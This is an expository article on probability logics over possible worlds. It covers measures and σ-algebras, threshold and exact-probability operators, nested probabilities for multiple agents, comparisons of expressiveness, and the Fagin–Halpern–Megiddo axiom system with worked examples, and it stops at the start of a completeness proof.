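# Logics of probability over possible worlds: operators, semantics, axioms and frequency readings

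## What does it mean to put probabilities on possible worlds?

Probability logics are formal systems for reasoning about how likely statements are. Some add expressions for probability to a logical language, so that "it will rain with probability at least 0.7" becomes a formula that a reasoner can negate, combine with other formulas or use as a premise. Such formulas get their meaning from a set of possible worlds and a probability measure on that set. The probability of a statement is the probability of the set of worlds where it is true. Philosophers often interpret this probability as a degree of belief, though the mathematics allows other readings. Another branch of the subject assigns probabilities to sets of objects, such as the birds that fly, instead of sets of worlds.

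### Worlds, extensions and necessity

The atomic sentences of a language are the statements that are not built from simpler ones. Let p be "the first toss lands heads" and q "the second toss lands heads". The connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then, false only when the first part is true and the second false) build compound formulas from these. A possible world, or state, is a point at which every atomic sentence is either true or false. Two coin tosses give four worlds, HH, HT, TH and TT. The truth values of p and q at a world determine the truth value of every compound formula there. For instance, p ∧ ¬q is true only at HT.

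The extension of a formula φ, written ⟦φ⟧, is the set of worlds where φ is true. So ⟦p⟧ is {HH, HT}, ⟦q⟧ is {HH, TH}, and ⟦p ∨ q⟧ is {HH, HT, TH}. Each connective corresponds to an operation on sets. The set ⟦φ ∧ ψ⟧ contains the worlds in both ⟦φ⟧ and ⟦ψ⟧, ⟦φ ∨ ψ⟧ contains the worlds in at least one of them, and ⟦¬φ⟧ contains the worlds not in ⟦φ⟧.

Possible worlds entered modern logic through modal logic, the study of necessity and possibility. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* describes a standard modal model as having three parts: a set W of worlds, an accessibility relation R that links each world to the worlds that count as possible from it, and a valuation V that fixes where each atomic sentence is true. The formula □φ, "necessarily φ", is true at a world when φ is true at every world accessible from it, and ◇φ, "possibly φ", is true when φ is true at one or more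 of those worlds. Suppose someone has seen the first toss but not the second. The worlds accessible from HH are then HH and HT, so at HH, □p is true, □q is false and ◇q is true. The idea that necessity is truth in all possible worlds goes back to Leibniz and the Jesuit Luis Molina, while the accessibility relation dates from the 1950s. The mathematics works equally well when the members of W are situations, stages of a process or states of information.

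A world is either accessible from another or it is not. From HH, the world HT is accessible whether the second coin is fair or so heavily loaded that tails almost never comes up. In *Probability as a Modal Operator*, Frisch and Haddawy (2013) explain that modal logic picks out the worlds that are possible from a given one, and that a probability distribution over them adds how possible each is.

### Measuring a finite set of worlds

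When W is finite, a probability measure μ on it amounts to assigning each world a non-negative weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The measure of a set of worlds is the sum of their weights, and the probability of a formula φ is μ(⟦φ⟧), the measure of its extension. Here are three measures on the same four worlds.

| World | p | q | Two fair, independent tosses | Second toss always matches the first | Uneven weights |
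|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | true | true | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| HT | true | false | 1/4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| TH | false | true | 1/4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| TT | false | false | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.2 |

The probability of p ∨ q, "at least one toss lands heads", is the sum of the weights of the worlds at which it is true (HH, HT and TH). Two fair tosses give 3/4. The uneven weights, from an example in Bacchus (2013), *On Probability Distributions Over Possible Worlds*, give 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.8. The same procedure works for formulas of any complexity. "Exactly one toss lands heads", or (p ∨ q) ∧ ¬(p ∧ q), has the extension {HT, TH}, so its probability is 1/2 in the first model, 0 in the second and 0.3 in the third.

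The familiar laws of probability follow from this definition. A tautology, a formula true whatever the truth values of its atomic sentences, has all of W as its extension, so its probability is 1. Logically equivalent formulas have the same extension, so they have the same probability. If φ and ψ cannot both be true, their extensions do not overlap, so the probability of φ ∨ ψ is the sum of their probabilities (finite additivity).

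One can also start from a function that assigns numbers directly to sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) requires such a function to be non-negative, to assign 1 to every tautology, and to be finitely additive. With finitely many atomic sentences, the two approaches are equivalent. For example, with just p and q, the values of p ∧ q, p ∧ ¬q, ¬p ∧ q and ¬p ∧ ¬q are the weights of the four worlds, and every other formula is equivalent to a disjunction of some of these four or to a contradiction, which has probability 0.

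### Why infinite models need more care

Now suppose the coin is tossed forever, so that each world is an infinite sequence of heads and tails. If the coin is fair and the tosses are independent, the first n results of any particular sequence have probability 1/2ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows. Every world therefore has probability 0, and we can't generally find the probability of a set of worlds by adding up their weights. The measure has to apply to sets directly.

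When there are infinitely many worlds, a probability measure cannot always assign a probability to every set of worlds. For example, if the worlds are infinite sequences of fair coin tosses, fairness requires that the probability of a set stay the same when heads and tails are swapped at any finite number of tosses. Under the usual axioms of set theory, no probability measure can meet this requirement, cover every set of sequences, and be countably additive, meaning that the probability of a union of countably many non-overlapping sets is the sum of their probabilities. A model with infinitely many worlds therefore specifies which sets have a probability. These measurable sets must form a σ-algebra, which is a collection that contains the set of all worlds W, the complement of each of its members, and the union of any countable list of its members. A list is countable if it is finite or can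 be numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on. The measure is countably additive on this σ-algebra.

Even ordinary statements can require the countable case. "Some toss lands heads" is true when the first head comes at toss 1, or at toss 2, or at toss 3, and so on, and these cases do not overlap. Its probability is therefore 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1. Yet the statement is false at the world where every toss lands tails. So a statement can have probability 1 without being true at all worlds, and its negation then has probability 0 without being impossible. Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, call the consequences for learning a matter of dogmatism. Someone who starts with probability 0 for "every toss lands tails" will still give it probability 0 after seeing a thousand tails in a row, because conditioning on evidence never raises a probability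 of 0.

If the extension of every atomic sentence is measurable, so is the extension of every formula built from them with the connectives, because a σ-algebra is closed under complements and countable unions. But we may choose to leave some sets out of the σ-algebra, even in a finite model. Suppose the first coin is fair and nothing is known about the second. The measurable sets might then be only W, the empty set, {HH, HT} and {TH, TT}, with probability 1/2 for each of the last two. The formula q has no probability in this model. The best substitute is a pair of bounds. The inner measure of ⟦q⟧ is the measure of the largest measurable set inside it, which is 0, and the outer measure is the measure of the smallest measurable set containing it, which is 1.

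### Probability is not a degree of truth

Classical connectives are truth-functional: the truth values of p and q determine that of p ∧ q. The probabilities of p and q generally do not determine that of p ∧ q, so probability is not just a finer scale of truth values running from false at 0 to true at 1. The table shows this for two fair tosses, where p and q each have probability 1/2. If the tosses are independent, p ∧ q has probability 1/4, but if the second always matches the first, it has probability 1/2. If the second toss always came out opposite to the first, the probability would be 0. In general, P(p) and P(q) only confine P(p ∧ q) to a range, from the larger of 0 and P(p) + P(q) − 1 up to the smaller of P(p) and P(q).

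Logicians have disagreed about whether probabilities are truth values. Hans Reichenbach and Hugues Leblanc treated them as generalised truth values. So did the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, whose *Probabilistic Logic* (1986) uses "probability" and "truth value" interchangeably when discussing uncertain beliefs. Alfred Tarski and Ernest Adams rejected the identification because probabilities are not truth-functional. Frisch and Haddawy also reject it, and propose that probability runs from impossibility to necessity. Their example is a coin that is certain to land heads or tails. If "heads or tails" is true, then one of the two is true. But if "heads or tails" is necessary, it does not follow that either one is necessary, unless the coin has two identical faces. Probability 1 behaves like necessity here, because "heads or tails" has probability 1 but neither "heads" nor "tails" does. This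 seems the better view, subject to the proviso above about infinite models. Nilsson's mathematics is unaffected, because he computes the probability of each sentence from sets of worlds and never from the probabilities of its parts.

### Probability in the argument or in the formula

Two different projects are called probability logic. In the first, the formulas are those of ordinary logic, and probability appears only in the account of which conclusions follow from which premises. A typical question is how uncertain the conclusion of a valid argument can be, given the uncertainty of its premises. Patrick Suppes proved in 1966 that the conclusion's uncertainty (1 minus its probability) is never more than the sum of the premises' uncertainties, so if three premises each have an uncertainty of 1/11, the conclusion's uncertainty is at most 3/11.

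Nilsson's method belongs to this project as well. Take the argument from p and p → q to q. Every world at which q is true is one at which p → q is true, so the probability of q is at most that of p → q. For the lower bound, note that at least one of p and p → q is true at every world, and that both are true exactly where p ∧ q is. The probabilities of the two premises therefore add up to 1 + P(p ∧ q), and since q is at least as probable as p ∧ q,

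P(p) + P(p → q) − 1 ≤ P(q) ≤ P(p → q).

If the premises have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the probability of q is between 0.7 and 0.8. The premises don't narrow this range further, because the worlds where p is false have a total weight of 0.1, and q may be true at all of them or none.

The second project puts the probability claim inside the formula, using either a weight term w(φ) that denotes the probability of φ or an operator that means "with probability at least r". A single formula can then mix facts with probabilities, as in Frisch and Haddawy's example "Jane plays the saxophone and is probably Miss America". It can also put one probability inside another, as in "with probability 1/2, the coin is one that lands heads with probability 2/3". The notation can distinguish claims that sound alike. Frisch and Haddawy borrow a cartoon in which a general offers the President two missile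 defences. Plan A has an 80% chance of stopping each missile, and plan B has an 80% chance of stopping all the missiles. Plan B stops each missile with probability at least 0.8, so it is at least as good as plan A and may be far better. Against ten missiles, if plan A's successes are independent, plan A stops all ten with a probability of only about 0.11.

A formula about probability is either true or false. For example, "w(p ∧ q) = 1/4" is true in the model of two fair, independent tosses and false in the model where the tosses always match. Negation, conjunction and consequence keep their classical meaning for such formulas, so the standard questions about a logic apply unchanged to this second project.

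### Validity, proof and decision

A formula is valid when it is true at every world of every model of the kind in question. An axiom system consists of starting formulas, called axioms, and rules for deriving further formulas. The system is sound if it proves only valid formulas, and weakly complete if it proves every valid formula. It is strongly complete if, for any set of premises, finite or infinite, it can prove every consequence of the set from those premises. A logic is compact if a set of formulas has a model whenever each of its finite subsets has one. Ordinary propositional logic is compact, but propositional probability logics generally are not, and for them a system can be weakly complete without being strongly complete.

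A logic is decidable if some mechanical procedure can always determine, in finitely many steps, whether a given formula is valid. Truth tables do this for propositional logic. First-order logic, which adds the quantifiers "for all x" and "there is an x", has no such procedure. Bacchus points out that this limits Nilsson's method, which starts by listing the consistent combinations of truth values for a set of sentences, because no mechanical procedure can test every set of first-order sentences for consistency.

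### From Carnap to IBM

According to Gaifman and Snir, Rudolf Carnap was the first to set up a programme of defining probabilities on the sentences of a formal language. His language had a list of names, finitely many one-place predicates and no quantifiers. He also required the probabilities to be symmetric, which Gaifman and Snir describe as extremely restrictive. Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, moved to a full first-order language and arbitrary probabilities. The hard part is the quantifiers, which can range over infinitely many objects. In the version that Gaifman and Snir later used, where the objects are the natural numbers, the probability of "there is an n such that φ(n)" must be the least upper bound of the probabilities of finite disjunctions of its instances. For "some toss lands heads", these disjunctions have probabilities 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so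 on, so the sentence has probability 1, in agreement with the infinite sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + .... Dana Scott and Peter Krauss extended Gaifman's work considerably in 1966. Nicholas Rescher had approached the subject from modal logic in 1962, reading probability 1 as necessity and showing that, with finitely many possibilities, the result is the modal system S5.

Nilsson came to the topic from artificial intelligence. The expert systems of the time reasoned from rules that the human experts themselves were unsure of, and many used improvised methods to combine the numbers expressing this uncertainty. Nilsson proposed a semantics to replace these methods. He listed the consistent combinations of truth values for the sentences being considered, treated each combination as a set of possible worlds, and looked for probabilities for those sets that fit the probabilities already given. Usually many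 distributions fit, so the method gives bounds on a sentence's probability rather than a single value.

Nilsson's 1986 language had no formula that meant "the probability of this is less than 1/3". In *A logic for reasoning about probabilities* (1988), Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern and Nimrod Megiddo introduced a language that can express this, and also that one event is at least twice as probable as another. When all events are measurable, their logic is essentially a formal version of the propositional part of Nilsson's. They also treated events that are not measurable, and found that this case corresponds exactly to replacing probabilities with the belief functions of Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, which allow the degrees of belief in a statement and in its negation to add up to less than 1. For both cases they gave a complete axiom system and proved that deciding whether a formula has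 a model is NP-complete, as it is for propositional logic without probabilities.

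## What do "at least r" and "exactly r" operators say?

Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo put probabilities into formulas by comparing weight terms. Many probability logics manage with something simpler. For each rational number r from 0 to 1, they add an operator L_r to propositional logic and read L_r φ as "φ has probability at least r". Zhou (2014), in *Probability Logic for Harsanyi Type Spaces*, interprets the operator in models that have a set of possible worlds, a valuation, a σ-algebra of measurable sets, and a function that gives each world w its own probability measure μ_w. The truth clause is:

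L_r φ is true at w if and only if μ_w(⟦φ⟧) ≥ r.

The formula L_r φ is true at a world w if the measure belonging to w gives φ a probability of at least r. If every world has the same measure, the truth of L_r φ doesn't depend on w. In the example of two coin tosses with uneven weights (HH 0.5, HT 0.1, TH 0.2, TT 0.2), the probability of p, "the first toss lands heads", is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so L_0.6 p is true and L_0.7 p is false.

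*Modal Semantics for Reasoning with Probability and Uncertainty* (2024) points out that an "at least 0.5" formula puts a lower bound on one definite probability in the model. The English reading can mislead because it sounds like a vague degree of confidence.

### Defining the other bounds

The "at least r" operator is enough to express upper bounds, exact values and strict inequalities. The probability of ¬φ is 1 minus the probability of φ, so φ has probability at most r if and only if ¬φ has probability at least 1 − r. The other definitions follow from this one.

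| Meaning | Notation | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| φ has probability at most r | M_r φ | L_(1−r) ¬φ |
| φ has probability exactly r | E_r φ | L_r φ ∧ M_r φ |
| φ has probability less than r | ¬L_r φ | negation of "at least r" |
| φ has probability more than r | ¬M_r φ | negation of "at most r" |

With the uneven weights, ¬p has probability 0.4, so L_0.4 ¬p is true. This formula is M_0.6 p by definition, and together with L_0.6 p it gives E_0.6 p.

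The position of the negation sign matters. ¬L_(1/2) p means that p has probability below 1/2, while L_(1/2) ¬p means that p has probability at most 1/2. If p is the proposition that a fair coin lands heads, the first formula is false and the second is true.

Pourmahdian and Zoghifard (2018), in *Probability Logic*, treat M_r as a basic operator alongside L_r. They also study restricted languages in which negation applies only to atomic sentences, where the definition of M_r φ is not always available if φ itself contains an operator. They note that L_r φ is false at a world exactly when M_s φ is true at that world for some s smaller than r. No single s works for all models. If r is 1/2, for example, the probability of φ could be 0.49, 0.499, or still closer to 1/2.

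### How L_r differs from necessity

Like the necessity operator □, L_r is monotonic, meaning that if φ implies ψ, then L_r φ implies L_r ψ. This holds because every world in ⟦φ⟧ is then also in ⟦ψ⟧. L_r(φ ∧ ψ) therefore implies both L_r φ and L_r ψ.

The converse also holds for □, because if φ and ψ are both true at every accessible world, so is φ ∧ ψ, but it fails for L_r. Let p be "a fair coin lands heads". Then L_(1/2) p and L_(1/2) ¬p are both true, but L_(1/2)(p ∧ ¬p) is false, because p ∧ ¬p is true at no world and so has probability 0.

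A threshold above 1/2 rules out this particular example, because φ and ¬φ cannot both have a probability above 1/2. It does not save the principle. For any r from 1/2 up to but not including 1, take three worlds with weights 1 − r, 1 − r and 2r − 1. Let p be true at the first and third worlds and q at the second and third. Each then has probability r, but p ∧ q is true only at the third world and has probability 2r − 1, which is less than r. When r is 0.9, the conjunction has probability 0.8. (For r below 1/2, the fair coin already provides a counterexample.)

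The loss grows with the number of conjuncts. Ten statements with probability 0.9 each can have a conjunction with probability 0. In a lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, "this ticket loses" has probability 0.999 for each ticket, but "all the tickets lose" has probability 0. Henry Kyburg built his lottery paradox on cases like this.

A modal operator □ is normal if □(φ → ψ) and □φ yield □ψ, and if □φ is valid whenever φ is. Every normal operator is closed under conjunction. L_r is not closed under conjunction when r is strictly between 0 and 1, so it is not normal for those values. Any operator defined as "true at all accessible worlds" is normal, so no accessibility relation can reproduce L_r. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the same is true of the "probably" operator that Charles Hamblin introduced in 1959, if "probably" means that the probability reaches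 some threshold above 1/2.

Neighbourhood semantics can handle such operators. It gives each world a collection of sets of worlds, called its neighbourhoods, instead of a single set of accessible worlds. The operator applies to φ at a world when ⟦φ⟧ is one of that world's neighbourhoods. For L_r, the neighbourhoods of w are the sets whose measure at w is at least r. Raising r can only remove sets from this collection, so the collections for different thresholds are nested. *Modal Semantics for Reasoning with Probability and Uncertainty* uses a nested system of this kind, with one level for each probability.

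### The extreme cases, L_1 and L_0

L_1 is normal. If φ and ψ both have probability 1, then ¬φ and ¬ψ both have probability 0, so ¬φ ∨ ¬ψ also has probability 0 and φ ∧ ψ has probability 1. Zhou derives the principle that L_1 φ and L_r ψ together imply L_r(φ ∧ ψ), so conjoining ψ with a formula of probability 1 does not lower the threshold r.

In a finite model where every set is measurable, L_1 is a necessity operator. The worlds accessible from w are those to which μ_w gives positive weight, and L_1 φ is true at w when φ is true at all of them. At least one world is always accessible because the weights add up to 1, so L_1 φ and L_1 ¬φ are never both true. But w is not accessible from itself if μ_w gives it weight 0, and then L_1 φ can be true at w even though φ is false there. On the degree-of-belief reading, this means a person can be certain of something false.

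The match between L_1 and necessity fails in infinite models, as it did with the endless coin tosses. Frisch and Haddawy give an example with quantifiers, in which a real number between 0 and 1 is picked at random. For each number, the probability that it is not picked is 1, but the probability that some number is picked is also 1. If we replace "with probability 1" with "necessarily", the two statements contradict each other, since a world where some number is picked is a world where a particular number is picked. So L_1 holds for a conjunction of finitely or countably many statements whenever it holds for each of them, but it can fail for an "all" statement with uncountably many instances even when it holds for each instance.

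L_0 φ is true at every world for every φ, including contradictions, because no probability is below 0. This technically makes L_0 normal as well. It behaves like □ at a world with no accessible worlds, where □φ is true for every φ because there is no accessible world where φ is false. M_1 φ is likewise true at every world for every φ.

### Probabilities of probabilities

L_r φ is itself a formula, so we can put another operator in front of it, provided its extension is measurable. To ensure this, Zhou requires that, for every measurable set E and every rational r, the worlds w where μ_w(E) ≥ r form a measurable set, as do Pourmahdian and Zoghifard.

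Nesting is most useful when there is more than one agent. Each agent then has a measure at each world, and a superscript on the operator shows whose measure to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with four worlds and two players. Player a chooses between p and ¬p, and player b chooses between q and ¬q.

| World | p | q | Weights for a | Weights for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
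| 1 | true | true | world 1: 1/2, world 2: 1/2 | world 1: 1/2, world 3: 1/2 |
| 2 | true | false | world 1: 1/2, world 2: 1/2 | world 2: 1/4, world 4: 3/4 |
| 3 | false | true | world 3: 1/3, world 4: 2/3 | world 1: 1/2, world 3: 1/2 |
| 4 | false | false | world 3: 1/3, world 4: 2/3 | world 2: 1/4, world 4: 3/4 |

Each player is certain of their own choice and unsure of the other's. At world 2, for instance, a gives probability 1 to p and b gives probability 1 to ¬q.

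To find the probability that b assigns, at world 2, to the statement that a gives q a probability of exactly 1/2, we first evaluate the inner statement about a.

1. The sentence q is true at worlds 1 and 3.
2. At worlds 1 and 2, a's measure of that set is 1/2. At worlds 3 and 4 it is 1/3. So the extension of E^a_(1/2) q consists of worlds 1 and 2.
3. At world 2, b gives weight 0 to world 1 and weight 1/4 to world 2, so b's measure of that extension is 1/4.

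Hence E^b_(1/4) E^a_(1/2) q is true at world 2. Player b's certainty that q is false doesn't matter here, because the formula concerns b's probability for a's opinion of q. The same formula is also true at world 4. At world 2, player a gives the set of these two worlds probability 1/2, so E^a_(1/2) E^b_(1/4) E^a_(1/2) q is true there too.

The same table can describe a machine with two buttons, where the weights are the probabilities of moving to each state. From state 2, pressing a leads to state 1 or state 2 with probability 1/2 each. Pressing b makes p false with probability 1/2 from state 1 and 3/4 from state 2. So at state 2, pressing a has probability 1/2 of leading to a state from which b makes p false with probability exactly 1/2. The overall probability that p is false after pressing a and then b is a different quantity, (1/2 × 1/2) + (1/2 × 3/4) = 5/8.

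Nesting one player's operators adds nothing in this example. At world 1, a assigns all her probability to worlds 1 and 2, and she has the same measure at both, so she is certain of her own probabilities. Models of this sort are called Harsanyi type spaces, after John Harsanyi, who introduced them in the 1960s to study games whose players lack information. Zhou proved that if ψ combines an agent's own probability statements using only ¬, ∧ and ∨, then that agent's L_r ψ is equivalent to ψ for every r above 0.

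With two agents, the formulas no longer collapse like this. Zhou counted the maximal consistent sets of formulas in a language with finitely many atomic sentences and finitely many thresholds. Each such set describes one possible situation as completely as the language allows. There are finitely many of these sets for one agent, but as many as there are real numbers for two.

### Why a fixed measure makes nesting redundant

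Suppose every world has the same measure μ, as in Nilsson's models. Then L_r φ, like any statement about probability, is true at every world or at none, so its probability is 1 or 0. For any s above 0, L_s L_r φ is therefore equivalent to L_r φ. Speranski and Grefenshtein, in *On the complexity of first-order logics of probability*, note this redundancy in Halpern's logic with one distribution over the worlds. For a property U, "it has non-zero probability that U(x) has non-zero probability" and "it has probability 1 that U(x) has non-zero probability" both mean that U(x) has non-zero probability.

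With a fixed measure, we can also remove the nesting from mixed formulas. An inner probability formula is true everywhere or false everywhere, so we can consider the two cases separately and replace it with a tautology in one and a contradiction in the other. For example, a sentence from Frisch and Haddawy gives a probability of 0.2 to cloudy weather with a 30% chance of rain, or E_0.2(cloudy ∧ E_0.3 rain). With a fixed measure, this is equivalent to E_0.2 cloudy ∧ E_0.3 rain. The original sentence allows the chance of rain to vary from one possible situation to another, which a single measure cannot represent. The sentence "with probability 1/2, the coin is one that lands heads with probability 2/3" is false in every model with a fixed measure and can be true only with world-dependent measures.

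### Thresholds compared with sums

The operators so far compare one probability with one number. Formulas with linear combinations of weight terms, such as w(p) − w(q) ≥ 0, can compare probabilities with each other. There are two ways to measure how much this adds. One is to ask whether the richer language can distinguish two models that the poorer language cannot. *Probing the Quantitative—Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Ibeling, Icard and colleagues, 2023) uses the other, on which one language is at least as expressive as a second if every formula of the second is true in exactly the same models as some formula of the first.

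Lorenz Demey and Joshua Sack showed in 2015 that the two tests give different results, both of which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. The first is that whenever a formula with linear combinations is true in one model and false in another, some formula without them also distinguishes the two models. This is because thresholds determine every probability. If p has different probabilities in two models, some rational r lies between them, and L_r p is true in one model and false in the other.

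Their second result is that no single formula without linear combinations is true in exactly the models where w(p) − w(q) ≥ 0. A small example makes this plausible. Suppose a formula uses only multiples of 0.1 as thresholds. In one model, let p ∧ ¬q have probability 0.34, ¬p ∧ q 0.32 and ¬p ∧ ¬q 0.34. In another, the first two values are swapped. Now p is more probable than q in the first model and less probable in the second. But p has moved only from 0.34 to 0.32 and ¬p from 0.66 to 0.68, and the probability of no combination of p and q has crossed a multiple of 0.1, so the formula cannot distinguish the models. A threshold of 0.33 would separate this pair, but any one formula has finitely many thresholds, so it would fail to separate some closer pair.

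The infinite set of threshold formulas L_r q → L_r p, one for each rational r, is true exactly when p is at least as probable as q. Languages with sums can express this comparison in a single formula, as can languages that only compare probabilities, without numbers. Similarly, sums let us state additivity in one formula, w(φ ∧ ψ) + w(φ ∧ ¬ψ) = w(φ). Without sums, we need a separate formula for each pair of numbers a and b: if φ ∧ ψ has probability a and φ ∧ ¬ψ has probability b, then φ has probability a + b. The gain from sums is therefore in what a single formula can express, which matters a good deal for writing axioms and for proofs with finitely many premises.

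Adding products of weight terms also makes a language more expressive, even though Ibeling and colleagues prove that linear formulas can already distinguish any two different measures. Consider the condition that p ∧ q has probability 1/2 and that the probability of p given q equals the probability of q. Then (1/2)/w(q) = w(q), so w(q) = 1/√2, which is irrational. No linear formula is equivalent to this condition, because every satisfiable linear formula has a model in which all probabilities are rational. Products also make it possible to state independence, as w(p)w(q) = w(p ∧ q).

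### "Exactly" as the basic operator

E_r is easy to define from L_r, but its behaviour is less regular. It isn't even monotonic, since E_r p can be true when E_r of a weaker statement is false. For example, let p be the statement that the first of two independent fair coin tosses lands heads, and q the statement that the second does. Then E_(1/2) p is true, but p ∨ q has probability 3/4, so E_(1/2)(p ∨ q) is false.

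The "exactly r" operator E_r is also too weak to define L_r. Any formula built with E-operators mentions finitely many numbers. In a two-world model where p is true at one world, we can give p a probability just above 1/2 or just below it, avoiding all those numbers and 1 minus each of them. Every statement in the formula that assigns an exact probability to p or ¬p is then false in both cases, so the formula has the same truth value in both, whereas L_(1/2) p is true only in the first. If the subscripts must be rational, even infinitely many E-formulas cannot distinguish a model where p has probability 1/√2 from one where it has probability 1/√3, although L-formulas can.

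Frisch and Haddawy avoid both problems by letting their basic operator take either one real number, for an exact value, or two, for an interval. "At least r" is then the interval from r to 1. The drawback is that the language has uncountably many formulas. A logic with only exact probabilities has the advantage of being strongly complete, as Schröder and Pattinson (2009) proved in *Strong Completeness of Coalgebraic Modal Logics*.

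### Probabilities that lie in a given set

Ognjanović and Rašković (1999), in *Some probability logics with new types of probability operators*, generalised exact values to sets of values. Their formula Q_F φ is true when the measure of ⟦φ⟧ belongs to F, where F is a set of rational numbers from 0 to 1 for which a mechanical procedure can decide membership. If F contains only r, then Q_F is E_r, and if F is finite, Q_F φ is a disjunction of formulas of the form E_r φ. An infinite F can express conditions that no such disjunction can. Marković and Rašković (2020), in *Some New Probability Operators*, give the example of a probability of the form (3n + 1)/(4n + 7), where n is a positive whole number.

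Ognjanović and Rašković proved that earlier probability languages could not define these operators. The example shows why threshold formulas cannot. Its fractions begin 4/11, 7/15, 10/19 and increase towards 3/4 without reaching it. A threshold formula has either a largest threshold below 3/4 or none there at all, so it cannot distinguish between the numbers in some interval just below 3/4. That interval contains infinitely many of the fractions and infinitely many other numbers.

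But Q_F does not replace L_r either, at least where probabilities can be irrational. If p has probability 1/√2, then L_(1/2) p is true, but Q_F p is false even if F contains every rational from 1/2 to 1. The choice of sets also affects whether the logic is decidable. According to the overview *Real-time and Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2010), a family of logics with these operators is undecidable in general but has a decidable sublanguage.

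## Which axioms govern probability operators without quantifiers?

Sums of weight terms can state additivity in one formula, and this is a large part of why the language of Fagin and colleagues has a short axiom system. The full version of their paper appeared in 1990. The basic formulas of the language are linear inequalities of the form

a₁w(φ₁) + … + aₙw(φₙ) ≥ b,

where φ₁, …, φₙ are propositional formulas and a₁, …, aₙ and b are numbers. The connectives combine these inequalities into larger formulas. A model has one fixed measure μ, and each w(φᵢ) denotes μ(⟦φᵢ⟧) in it. No weight term occurs inside another, so a formula is true or false of the model as a whole. (Versions with a separate weight for each agent do allow nesting.)

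The language needs only one comparison sign, ≥, and defines equations and strict inequalities as L_r does. "The probability of p is at most 1/3" is written −w(p) ≥ −1/3, and "p is at least twice as probable as q" is written w(p) − 2w(q) ≥ 0.

### The axioms and rules

Ivanovska and Giese's *Probabilistic Logic with Conditional Independence Formulae* lists the whole system as five axioms and two rules. In the table, f and g are any formulas of the language, and φ and ψ are propositional formulas.

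| Subject | Axiom or rule |
|---|---|
| Propositional reasoning | Every instance of a propositional tautology is an axiom, for example f ∨ ¬f |
| Propositional reasoning | From f and f → g, infer g |
| Linear inequalities | Every instance of a valid formula about linear inequalities is an axiom |
| Probability | w(φ) ≥ 0 |
| Probability | w(true) = 1 |
| Probability | w(φ) = w(φ ∧ ψ) + w(φ ∧ ¬ψ) |
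| Probability | If φ and ψ are logically equivalent, infer w(φ) = w(ψ) |

The axiom about linear inequalities is usually called Ineq. In *A Logic for Reasoning about Upper Probabilities*, Halpern and Pucella form its instances from formulas that are true for all real values of their unknowns, such as "if x + y ≥ 1 and y ≤ 1/3, then x ≥ 2/3". They replace each unknown with a weight term, using the same term wherever that unknown occurs.

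Ineq supplies arithmetic but nothing specific to probability. It doesn't yield w(φ) ≥ 0, because x ≥ 0 is false for some real numbers. Nor does it yield w(p ∧ q) = w(q ∧ p), because it treats these as two unrelated unknowns. The last four lines of the table fill these gaps, and the other laws of finite probability follow. For example, if φ implies ψ, then ψ ∧ φ is equivalent to φ, so additivity gives w(ψ) = w(φ) + w(ψ ∧ ¬φ). The last term is not negative, so w(ψ) ≥ w(φ).

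### Deriving a probability of 4/7

Suppose that p ∨ q has probability 6/7 and p → q has probability 5/7. The axioms determine the probability of q exactly.

1. Additivity, with p ∨ q as φ and q as ψ, gives w(p ∨ q) = w((p ∨ q) ∧ q) + w((p ∨ q) ∧ ¬q).
2. The formula (p ∨ q) ∧ q is equivalent to q, and (p ∨ q) ∧ ¬q is equivalent to p ∧ ¬q. The rule for equivalent formulas therefore turns step 1 into w(p ∨ q) = w(q) + w(p ∧ ¬q).
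3. Additivity, with true as φ and p → q as ψ, gives w(true) = w(true ∧ (p → q)) + w(true ∧ ¬(p → q)).
4. The two formulas on the right are equivalent to p → q and p ∧ ¬q, and w(true) = 1. So 1 = w(p → q) + w(p ∧ ¬q).
5. Since w(p → q) = 5/7, Ineq gives w(p ∧ ¬q) = 2/7.
6. Since w(p ∨ q) = 6/7, Ineq and step 2 give w(q) = 6/7 − 2/7 = 4/7.

The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which gives the general equation w(q) = w(p ∨ q) + w(p → q) − 1. The probabilities of the premises usually determine only a range for the probability of the conclusion, as in the argument from p and p → q to q. Here they determine an exact value, because at every world at least one of the premises p ∨ q and p → q is true, and both are true exactly where q is. Their probabilities therefore add up to 1 plus the probability of q.

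### The same problem as a linear system

A second method is to look for a model directly. There are four ways to assign truth values to p and q, so the model has one world for each assignment, and the weight of each world is an unknown.

| World | Weight | p ∨ q | p → q |
|---|---|---|---|
| p true, q true | x₁ | true | true |
| p true, q false | x₂ | true | false |
| p false, q true | x₃ | true | true |
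| p false, q false | x₄ | false | true |

The premises, together with the requirement that the weights add up to 1, give three equations:

- x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ = 1
- x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 6/7
- x₁ + x₃ + x₄ = 5/7

All four unknowns must also be at least 0. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives x₄ = 1/7, and subtracting the third from the first gives x₂ = 2/7. That leaves x₁ + x₃ = 4/7, which is the probability of q. One model has x₁ = x₃ = 2/7.

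The system has many other solutions, because it does not fix how the 4/7 is divided between x₁ and x₃. The probability of p is x₁ + x₂, so it can be anything from 2/7 to 6/7. The system therefore fixes the probability of q but not that of p, which the derivation from the axioms did not show.

The method also detects impossible premises. If p ∨ q had probability 1/2 and p → q had probability 1/4, the equations would require x₄ = 1/2 and x₂ = 3/4, which add up to more than 1. These premises also contradict the axioms, because the same six steps lead to w(q) = −1/4, which violates non-negativity.

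### Why the axioms are complete

Fagin and colleagues proved that every consistent formula has a model, where a formula is consistent if its negation is not provable from the axioms. This is equivalent to weak completeness, which says that every valid formula is provable. If g is valid, ¬g has no model, so ¬g is inconsistent. This means ¬¬g is provable, and so is g.

To find a model for a consistent formula f, the proof turns f into a linear system.

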